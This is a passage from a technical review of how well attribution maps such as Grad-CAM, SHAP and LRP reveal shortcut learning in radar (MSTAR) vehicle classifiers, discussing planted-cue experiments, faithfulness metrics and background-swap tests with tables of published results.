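This would be a useful warning sign if it held up, because a commander doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. But Wijeratne and colleagues judged the maps by eye and present only a few examples. At 99.2 percent accuracy, the network made only about 20 to 25 errors on the entire test set. The pattern could also come from how the maps are scaled. If the vehicle gives no clear evidence for any type, all the values are small, and a map rescaled to its own maximum will show scattered noise in red. The two errors they describe fit this explanation, since the network gave its wrong answers probabilities of only 46 and 27 percent. On MSTAR, the background usually indicates the right type, so the maps for many correct answers should also show heat on the background.

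### Nine methods and six networks

Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories compared maps more systematically in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024). They used SAMPLE, a dataset with ten types of military vehicle in which every real radar image has a simulated counterpart. They trained six networks, ranging from ShuffleNet (0.35 million parameters) to VGG16 (134 million), on the simulated images, and the networks classified 87 to 94 percent of the real images correctly. Then they applied nine attribution methods to 400 images. The methods included gradient saliency, integrated gradients, occlusion and two forms of SHAP, but not Grad-CAM.

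They rated each method on four qualities:

| Quality | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Hide random sets of pixels and see whether the score falls most for the sets that the map rates highly |
| Robustness | Change the image slightly and measure how much the map changes |
| Complexity | Measure how far the map concentrates on a few pixels |
| Randomization | Compare the map for the right type with the map for a randomly chosen type, which should look different |

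Only the first measures whether the map accurately reflects the network's behavior. A map with one red pixel in an arbitrary place would score almost perfectly on complexity.

No method was best throughout. Gradient saliency had low faithfulness for all six networks but did well on complexity. Feature ablation, which blacks out small squares one at a time, seemed faithful for every network. Deconvolution, which runs the network's filters in reverse, seemed faithful only for the two EfficientNets. MNASNet's maps were among the less faithful under most methods, but not under Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods and several measures together. Feature ablation's good result calls for some caution because the method and the faithfulness test both hide pixels, so any errors caused by the fill that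 replaces those pixels will make them agree. Rankings are no more stable for photographs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, found that the faithfulness of Grad-CAM and its relatives varies with the network and its settings.

Bauer and colleagues also used automatically drawn outlines to measure how much each map highlights the target and the shadow. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen pixel inside the region has a higher value than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. VGG16's maps had nearly perfect AUC for the target and highlighted it clearly more than the shadow. The difference was smaller in MNASNet's maps, and the team concluded that VGG16 concentrates more on the target.

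They also warn that many of the nine methods use black as the baseline, so these methods give a shadow no influence even if the network relies on it. The comparison between VGG16 and MNASNet is still partly valid, because the same methods understate the shadow's influence in both networks. But MNASNet's maps were also less faithful under most methods, so they may be more spread out only because they are noisier.

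For studying shadows, Bauer and colleagues suggest deconvolution, gradient saliency and Input×Gradient. None of these needs a baseline, but each has a weakness. Input×Gradient multiplies by the pixel's brightness, which is near zero in a shadow unless the preprocessing has shifted the scale, so it gives shadows little importance, as a black baseline does. Deconvolution partly reconstructs the input image, according to research that Draelos and Carin review. Gradient saliency had low faithfulness in all six networks.

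The measures also leave open how much the clutter matters. Suppose the target covers 300 pixels that score 10 each, and the clutter covers 15,000 pixels that score 1 each. The AUC for the target is a perfect 1 because every target pixel outranks every clutter pixel, but the scores add up to 3,000 for the target and 15,000 for the clutter. The six networks also trained on simulated images, so they had no chance to memorize the real fields in the test images. This makes a map centered on the vehicle less surprising here than it would be for a network trained on MSTAR.

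### Maps designed for radar

Several teams think that Grad-CAM and related methods, developed on photographs, need adapting to radar. In *Self-Matching CAM*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) observed that on MSTAR these maps either cover only part of the vehicle or extend far beyond it. Their method shrinks the radar image, multiplies each feature map by it, and then combines the maps as usual. The resulting heat maps follow the vehicle's outline closely.

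Maps that multiply by brightness would highlight the target for almost any network, because the vehicle is the brightest thing in the image. For example, an ordinary map might give the target cell a 2 and the clutter cell a 4, correctly showing that the network relies more on the clutter. If the target is 6.9 times as bright as the ground, the average for the ZSU in Li's data, multiplying by brightness gives 13.8 for the target and 4 for the clutter. Clutter would have to matter 6.9 times as much as the target for the two to get equal values. Shadows hardly show up at all because they are so dark.

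Feng and colleagues went beyond inspecting the maps and tested them on an AlexNet that scored 98.5 percent. When they blacked out the part of each image where the map was hottest, the network's confidence in the right type fell by 97 percent. When they kept only that part, confidence fell by 0.2 percent, compared with 42 to 64 percent for five other kinds of map. This appears to be strong evidence that the network needs only the vehicle.

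But in their next experiment, Feng and colleagues gave the same network images masked in the same way, and it could not classify them, whichever kind of map was used to make the mask. A network that loses 0.2 percent of its confidence should still get nearly all of them right, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The second is more consistent with the result for Belloni's AlexNet, which got 34 percent right when only the target was visible. Feng and colleagues suggest that their network had learned coincidental clues unrelated to the target. If so, a faithful map should have highlighted those clues, but theirs highlighted the vehicle. The black fill could also explain the failure, in which case the experiment is little evidence about clues of any kind.

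Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, use a different method called SCC-CAM. They add increasing amounts of noise that resembles radar clutter to the whole chip until the network changes its answer. A feature map gets a high weight if its activation has changed a lot by then. Adding noise avoids black patches, which is an improvement, but the noisy chips are slightly less natural than the team believes. They argue that the sum of two Rayleigh-distributed quantities is also Rayleigh-distributed, but that property belongs to the normal distribution, not the Rayleigh.

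To evaluate the maps, they kept only the highlighted region of each MSTAR test chip, set the rest to black, and measured how much of its confidence the network lost. They also multiplied the loss by the share of the chip that the map highlights, so that a map can't win by highlighting everything. Lower is better in both cases, and all values are percentages:

| Network | Measure | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | SCC-CAM |
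|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Confidence lost | 59.6 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| VGG16 | Adjusted for area | 7.2 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| ResNet18 | Confidence lost | 60.5 | 55.9 | 52.8 |
| ResNet18 | Adjusted for area | 17.9 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Their own small network | Confidence lost | 46.0 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| Their own small network | Adjusted for area | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

SCC-CAM scores best in every row, but its lead on the unadjusted measure is a few points at most. With any of the three maps, the networks' confidence drops by between 42 and 61 percent. Either the maps leave out much of what the networks use, or the black fill causes most of the drop.

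The area adjustment rewards small maps regardless of whether they are accurate. A map that highlights an arbitrary 1 percent of the chip and destroys all of the network's confidence would score 100 × 0.01 = 1 percent, better than anything in the table. The adjustment also penalizes accurate maps in the case that matters most here. If a network relies on clutter all over the chip, an accurate map has to highlight most of the image.

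Cui and colleagues also trained new networks on only the highlighted regions. The networks trained on SCC-CAM's regions scored 76 to 81 percent on unaltered test chips. Like other tests that retrain, this one does not show what the original networks used.

The most recent of these methods has the weakest test. In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of multiplying by the radar image and add a separate weight for every cell. They trained a ResNet50 on satellite radar images of three kinds of ship and of aircraft, then compared six kinds of map by eye on 14 images. They prefer their own because it covers the targets almost completely and has little background noise. They also used the maps to draw boxes around the targets, which tests whether a map can locate a ship. Neither test checks whether the network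 used the areas that the map highlights.

Sun and colleagues found that Grad-CAM focused on the background in some images, and attributed this to the peculiarities of radar imaging. However, a standard ResNet50 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM on its last feature maps shows exactly what each cell contributes to the score. The heat on the background may therefore have been correct. Ships lie in water and aircraft stand on land, so the surroundings could easily have helped the network tell them apart. If they did, a method that removes this heat from the map would hide a shortcut that Grad-CAM had found.

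The underlying mistake is to judge a map by how well it matches the object. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object must never be used to measure a map's correctness, because a map for a network that recognizes boats by the water ought to highlight the water. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues still report overlap for their brain scans and photographs, but they also remove and restore pixels in order of importance and check that the maps change when they randomize the network's weights. Radar studies could adopt both checks, replacing the removed pixels with real clutter. A stricter check is to plant a known clue in the training images and see whether the map highlights it.

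## Do attribution maps find a shortcut when the right answer is known?

Nobody knows for certain how much a particular network relies on the ground in MSTAR images, so its attribution maps can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by adding a cue, such as a small tag in the corner, to the training images of only one class. A network trained on these images will usually learn to use the tag as a shortcut. A second network trains on the same images without tags, so nothing in its training links the tag to a class. Researchers then give both networks the same test image, so any difference between their maps must come from the networks.

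The second network is essential because the tag may be just as red in its map as in the first network's map, in which case the red does not show that the first map found the shortcut.

### Earlier checks

Julius Adebayo and his co-workers ran an earlier, cruder test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights recognizes nothing, so a map that stays the same can't show what the network learned. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation works like gradient saliency but discards negative values at every layer on the way back, which leaves a map that resembles a drawing of the image's edges.

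Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a similar fault in maps that use only a layer's activations, not the gradient of the class score. These maps barely changed when the team randomized the final part of the network, which does the classifying.

Passing this test shows only that the weights affect the map. Grad-CAM can highlight the target even when only the clutter raises the score, and it would still pass because randomizing the weights would change the map.

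Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark for attribution methods by pasting objects onto photographs of scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, so the object's pixels should matter more to the first network. Some methods were prone to false positives, meaning they gave importance to pixels that mattered little to the network.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

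Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur applied to the background. They used X-rays of knees with arthritis, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which a network sorts into five age groups. They paired each cue with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

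To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they computed a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not already assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the fraction that the network then assigned to that class. If adding the tag changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 hand images, the score was 0.9. They considered a network reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

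They then compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Maps compared | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The reliant network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | High |
| Unknown cue | Both networks' maps of an image without the cue | Low |
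| False alarm | Both networks' maps of an image with the cue | Low |

The unknown-cue measure represents the case where an engineer doesn't suspect the tag and happens to inspect images without one. If the reliant network's maps look normal on those images, the engineer gets no warning of the shortcut.

The team tested gradient saliency, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. For the hand X-rays, the results were:

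| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps did highlight the tag when the network relied on it. But they also highlighted it, to a lesser extent, when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal network's maps with the ideal map too. Each pair below gives the reliant network's similarity to the ideal map, then the normal network's:

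| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For the dogs, the difference is very small, and with gradient saliency the network that ignored the tag came closer to the ideal map. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue scores on all three tasks and also the highest scores for normal networks. This makes sense because the method draws edges, and a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

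Of the three cues, background blur is the most like radar clutter, because it covers everything around the object, has no outline of its own, and is visible only as texture. The maps for the network that relied on blur hardly resembled the ideal map, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

SSIM may exaggerate both findings. The ideal map for a tag is almost entirely black, so a faint map resembles it even without highlighting the tag, which raises the scores of normal networks. The ideal map for blur covers the whole background, and a map of scattered points matches it poorly even if most of the points are in the right area. An appendix table also lists much higher scores for blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a label that the paper doesn't define.

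The unknown-cue values are also ambiguous. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a cue that is absent from the image, but values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two networks' maps differed considerably. Two normal networks that started from different random weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and the conclusion depends on how much those maps would differ.

### What 200 people made of the maps

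The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only the network's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced each prediction, or scores from a concept method called TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible false cues. The median answers were:

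| | Normal network, no warning | Reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the reliant network. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure for maps. But the maps did raise some doubt. With them, ratings fell from 4 for the normal network to a neutral 3 for the reliant one, whereas people who saw only predictions never rated the reliant network lower.

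TCAV can test only for concepts that somebody thinks of, and it failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps contain plenty of information about shortcuts and that the measures were flawed. They showed that maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 of perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at practically zero. The teams probably scaled their maps differently, which can change the scores because SSIM includes small constants that push every comparison toward 1 when the pixel values are tiny.

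Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a second neural network, the judge:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted cue and 100 that don't.
2. Make integrated-gradients maps with 70 networks of each kind, and train the judge to tell from a single map which kind of network it came from.
3. Test the judge on maps from the 60 networks it has not met.

The judge's accuracy is the score, and 0.5 means that it is guessing. Accuracy stands in for a more exact quantity. If the judge were perfect, its average error in bits would be

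loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two collections of maps. D is 0 if the collections are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

On simple drawings of shapes, the judge was right 80 percent of the time when the cue was a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise over the whole image. On rendered 3D shapes, it was right at least 98.7 percent of the time for all three cues. People looking at the same maps often can't see any sign of the shortcut.

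However, the judge also succeeded on images for which a correct map should contain no clue. These images have no cue and belong to a class unrelated to the cue, so both kinds of network should recognize them by shape. With artificial "perfect" maps, the judge did no better than guessing on these images. With real maps, it scored between 59 and 69 percent on the drawings and at least 98 percent on the 3D shapes, so it must have used some other difference that the two kinds of training left in the networks. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a network extracts features for unrelated classes too. Because the judge can use such differences, its score doesn't measure how well a map shows where the shortcut is.

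The judge also trained on 140 labeled networks, and those that relied on a cue all used the same one as the reliant networks in the test. An engineer who has only one network and doesn't know what it has learned can't train such a judge.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked what determines whether a map highlights a feature. They placed a pale, translucent watermark near the top of photographs of cats and dogs, 4,800 of each, and trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

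- In the confounded version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the images of each animal had it.
- The third version had no watermarks.

In the confounded version, an ideal network would multiply the odds of "dog" by 0.8/0.2 = 4 when it detects the watermark and divide them by 4 when it doesn't. The trained networks did use this clue. The following figures give the chance, in percent, that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture:

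| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Clark and colleagues then made every test image in two versions, with and without the watermark, and measured its relative importance:

RIW = average importance of the watermark's pixels / average importance of all pixels

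They tested five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. For comparison, they also treated two pictures that involve no network as if they were maps: the output of an edge filter and the photograph itself. These are the averages for cat images with a watermark:

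| Map | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| The photograph itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the relative importance of the same pixels was mostly close to 1. With it, relative importance rose for every network, most of all for those trained without watermarks. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was informative during training, which is how the confounded and balanced networks differ, explained 2 to 3 percent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly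 reflect how conspicuous something is in the test image.

The second percentage exaggerates the contrast. Clark and colleagues calculated it from watermarked and unmarked images together, and the watermark causes so much variation that any other influence looks small. Their published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked images alone, whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variation. A viewer who saw only an image's relative importance could therefore guess the kind of training correctly about two times in three. These importance values are averages over five networks, so a single network's map would be less reliable.

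High importance for an uninformative watermark isn't always a mistake either. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when some test images had them, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs. A map that shows this effect is accurate, even though no shortcut is involved. Adding the watermark to each image and recording the change in output, as in the spurious score, would have shown how much of the importance reflected a real effect.

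Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each pixel's importance. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should consistently count in favor of "dog", and a map that kept the signs could show this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an example from portraits in which smiling people usually have a bolder watermark. In its LRP maps, a bold watermark counts toward "smiling" and against "not smiling", as expected from a network trained on these portraits. The signs make these maps more convincing than highlighting alone would.

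### Why bright pixels light up

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed only the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks, which were as accurate as the old ones. The pictures contained the same information as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance instead of more. So did integrated gradients for two of the three kinds of training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more.

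The methods that reversed probably did so because they multiply by a pixel's value or its difference from zero, so reversing the scale moves the extra credit from bright pixels to dark ones.

In a second study, researchers changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, which resembles a field that is darker or brighter than the others. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images scored 96.8 percent on similar images, using the same measure as before, but 64.3 percent when lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave altered images extra importance only when lightness had been informative in training, as a good method should.

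The shortcut is the conspicuous part of these photographs, whereas in MSTAR images the vehicle is conspicuous and the suspected shortcut is the dull ground around it. The same bias would therefore hide the shortcut in MSTAR images, because the map would highlight the vehicle even if the network had learned to identify the ground.

The bias could also be stronger in radar. In Li and colleagues' images, the ZSU was on average 6.9 times as bright as the ground. Suppose the vehicle covers 2 percent of the chip, the shadow 8 percent and the clutter the remaining 90 percent. If the shadow is black, the ZSU's relative importance, treating the chip itself as a map, is

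6.9 / (0.02 × 6.9 + 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0) ≈ 6.6

The corresponding value for the watermarked photographs is 1.4.

However, Clark and colleagues tested only one simple type of network on ordinary photographs and did not test Grad-CAM. Logarithmic scaling reduces the contrast between vehicle and ground, and the grain in radar clutter produces edges everywhere, so a method that responds to edges might highlight the clutter instead.

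A tester could easily check a radar map for this bias by adding a step that computes 1 − x in front of the trained network and giving the combined network negatives of the chips. Its answers would be exactly the same as the original network's answers on the original chips, so if the highlighting moved from the vehicle to the shadow, it must depend on the brightness scale.

A planted-cue test would be better still, and Li and colleagues have already trained suitable networks, one A-ConvNet on ordinary chips and another on chips with randomized ground brightness. The second relied far less on clutter. If an attribution method's maps look the same for both networks, the method can't detect the clutter shortcut.

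### Class activation maps on trial

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared 17 attribution maps, including Grad-CAM and two of its relatives. Their network detects AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They blurred each photo's patches in the order of importance given by a map and measured how far the network's score fell. A map counted as useful only if it lowered the score more than a random map did.

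Twelve maps passed on photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place, and eight passed on fully generated images. None of the three class activation maps passed on either kind of image, and Grad-CAM did worse than random on the generated ones. Methods that hide parts of the image did best, but this kind of test favors them, as it favored feature ablation in Bauer and colleagues' comparison. The detector is a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so these results are only weak evidence about Grad-CAM on a typical MSTAR network.

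The same maps did much worse on an earlier version of the detector. That version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did better than the random one. A method that succeeds in one study may therefore not work on another network, even for the same task.

Kuturin and colleagues also tested a simple blob in the middle of the picture, drawn without using the detector. It matched the edited areas about as well as their best map, with an average precision of 0.462 against 0.466. In MSTAR, the vehicle is at the center of every chip, so a central blob would always cover it.

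An early version of their detector also relied on a shortcut. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs, and the detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 largely by recognizing the format. When the team converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, which exposed the shortcut. An attribution map would have been little help because it shows where the evidence lies, and compression affects the whole picture.

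*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset where the background can't be a shortcut. The team placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or hollow, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class. Networks identified about 99 percent of the shapes correctly, so an ideal map should highlight only the shape. The team made maps with ten methods and checked which of the usual quality measures agreed with this ideal.

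The worst measure was average drop, which is how much the model's confidence falls when only the highlighted part of the image stays visible. A meaningless map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere scored about as well on it as real maps. Feng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues used this kind of measure for their radar maps.

A more dependable measure, called ROAD, removes pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and compares how far confidence falls. Domeniconi and colleagues combine ROAD with two other measures:

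ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

Coherency is high if masking the image with the map leaves the map unchanged, and complexity is the share of the image that the map highlights. ARCC agreed best with the ideal maps, but those maps were small. For a radar network that relies on clutter, the complexity term has the same flaw as Cui and colleagues' area adjustment.

This dataset also provides only part of a planted-cue test, because none of the networks has a shortcut to find. It can expose a method that wrongly highlights the background, but a method that highlights the object regardless of what the network has learned would score very well. On MSTAR, the second kind of error is more worrying.

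### Sorting maps into groups

Looking at maps one at a time can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts a large number of maps into groups. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

1. Make an LRP map for every image of a class, and shrink the maps to reduce noise.
2. Compute the similarity of each map to its nearest neighbors, for example with s = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades.
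3. Treat the maps as points in a network of links weighted by similarity, and compute coordinates that place strongly linked maps close together.
4. Look for clusters, and inspect a few images from each.

In their demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros are red, while all other digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clear clusters, one where the network recognizes the zeros by color and one where it recognizes them by shape. Nobody has to suspect the color in advance, which is an advantage over TCAV.

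But red and white zeros are also different images, and Clark's results suggest their maps might differ even if the network ignored color. Repeating the analysis with a network trained on randomly colored digits would settle this. If the two clusters still appeared, they would not be evidence of a shortcut.

Delzer and Bender also used SpRAy to label images for methods that repair networks. They report that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Both conditions apply to MSTAR. Most vehicle types appear only on their usual ground, so there may be no images without the shortcut to form a second cluster. The maps might instead cluster by the direction the vehicle faces, unless someone aligned the chips first.

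SpRAy's ability to use maps from the network's deeper layers could suit radar. These maps are hard for people to read, but they can separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the brightness and texture of the ground.

In the same study, repair methods based on explanations mostly outperformed the others when data were scarce and the shortcut was strong. But the most consistent of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't use attribution maps. It alters an image until the network changes its answer, and a person or a second network then checks whether the true class has changed too.

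### Turning a map into a test

A map can still help testers choose what to test. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected cue and making the map for the class that the cue favors. If the "T-62" maps keep highlighting a dark patch of ground beside the tank, the patch may affect the network's output, or it may just stand out from the grass. Testers can check by copying the patch into chips of the other nine types and counting how many the network now classifies as "T-62".

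If almost none change, the patch was probably just conspicuous. If most do, the network is using it as a shortcut. When the maps highlight nothing on the ground, there is no particular patch to copy, but the ground as a whole still needs testing, because a difference in texture or brightness may not show up on a map.

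## Does the answer change when the same target is put on another background?

In a background swap, researchers cut the vehicle out of a test chip, paste it onto other ground and run the original network on the result. This tests the effect of the background as a whole. If the network recognizes the T-62 by the field around it, it should label many vehicles of other types "T-62" when they are pasted into that field.

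### How to swap the ground

For a radar chip, the steps are:

1. Outline the vehicle and its shadow, for example with the SARbake masks.
2. Take new ground from another chip, or from a scene without vehicles, imaged at the same depression angle. If it contains a vehicle, cover that vehicle and its shadow with grass from the same chip.
3. Paste the vehicle and its shadow onto the new ground without turning or resizing them. Use the original radar magnitudes, and adjust the contrast only when the image is complete.
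4. Run the original network without retraining it.
5. Count how many answers changed, and how many of those changed to the type that the new ground belongs to.

The shadow moves with the vehicle because its outline depends on the vehicle's height and profile. Leaving the shadow behind would remove information about the vehicle, and the resulting errors would look like reliance on the background. The contrast adjustment comes last so that the new background keeps no trace of the brightness of the vehicle that originally stood there.

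The last step helps show why an answer changed. Suppose a network gets 40 of 100 swapped chips wrong. If the errors fell evenly on the nine wrong types, about 4 would name the type whose ground was swapped in. If 30 do, the network is identifying the type from the ground. If most of the 40 answers are "ZIL" whatever the ground, the network is more likely reacting to an unnatural image.

### Ground from the same type as a control

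A pasted image has rough edges and other faults that could cause errors on any background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced a control for this in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They pasted objects from photographs onto backgrounds from a random class, and onto backgrounds from other images of the object's own class. Both kinds of image have faults from cutting and pasting, but only the random backgrounds remove the link between background and class.

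In an invented radar example, a network might score as follows:

| Test images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original chips | 95% |
| Vehicle on ground from its own type | 88% |
| Vehicle on ground from another type | 60% |

Cutting out the target lowers the score by 7 points, from 95 to 88, and the misleading background lowers it by another 28, to 60. Without the middle row, a researcher would attribute the whole 35-point drop to the background.

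Testing the targets on ground not associated with any target type would separate the effect of losing a helpful clue from the effect of gaining a false one. If the network scored 76 percent on that ground, the lost clue would account for 12 points of the 28-point drop and the false clue for the other 16.

The control made a large difference in Xiao and colleagues' own results. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "vehicle". These are the scores, in percent, for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained only on those nine classes and one on all of ImageNet:

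| Training images | Original | Same-class background | Random background | Cost of the cut | Cost of the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |

Measured against the control, the loss due to the background was more than twice as large for the first network as for the second. Without the control, the two would seem to depend on backgrounds equally, because both lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds. Across all the networks tested, the loss due to the background was 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet.

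The study's best-known figures don't control for errors caused by cutting the object out of its original image. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their networks needed the background for about 35 percent of images, because the networks classified those images correctly in the original and wrongly on a random background. Some of those errors must come from the cutting, so 35 percent is probably too high. The study also found that for 87.5 percent of objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched many backgrounds for one that worked.

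A network trained on objects with random backgrounds, to reduce its dependence on them, had nearly identical scores on test images with same-class and random backgrounds. This suggests that swapping backgrounds can reveal when a network ignores them. Training on pasted images also gets a network used to rough edges around the objects, but that can't explain the similar scores, because both sets of test images have those edges.

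### A newer measurement on photographs

More recent networks still make more errors on unsuitable backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 public networks on 953,862 pasted images. The networks included CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and several sizes of ConvNeXt.

Instead of dividing backgrounds into same-class and random, they ranked them by how unlike the object's class they were. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike to the classifier have similar lists. The distance between classes i and j is

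D = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two lists, treated as vectors. The team averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after putting them on a common scale. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar backgrounds, depending on the network.

Every image in this comparison was made by pasting an object onto a background, so flaws in cutting out the objects can explain the fall only if they get worse with distance. Bersch and colleagues measured the jump in brightness and color at the edge of the pasted object in a separate sample of 30,000 images. Accounting for this jump barely changed the typical loss per 100 ranks, which went from 0.585 to 0.583 points. Accounting for size, position and how hard each object and background was had a larger effect, shrinking the average fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points.

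On some backgrounds, mostly human-made ones, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling. A swap test should therefore use many backgrounds, because results from only one or two could be misleading.

### Swaps on MSTAR

Radar networks lose far more. Peng and colleagues kept the vehicle and shadow from each MSTAR test chip and replaced the clutter with real ground from large scenes that the same sensor had recorded. They also tried black and random noise. The networks scored between 96 and 98 percent on the original chips, and their accuracy fell by these numbers of points:

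| Network | Black | Noise | Real ground | Real ground, after new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 55.5 | 27.7 | 47.6 | 0.9 |
| AM-CNN | 62.4 | 28.0 | 48.9 | 0.5 |
| MVGGNet | 78.2 | 53.4 | 69.7 | −0.1 |
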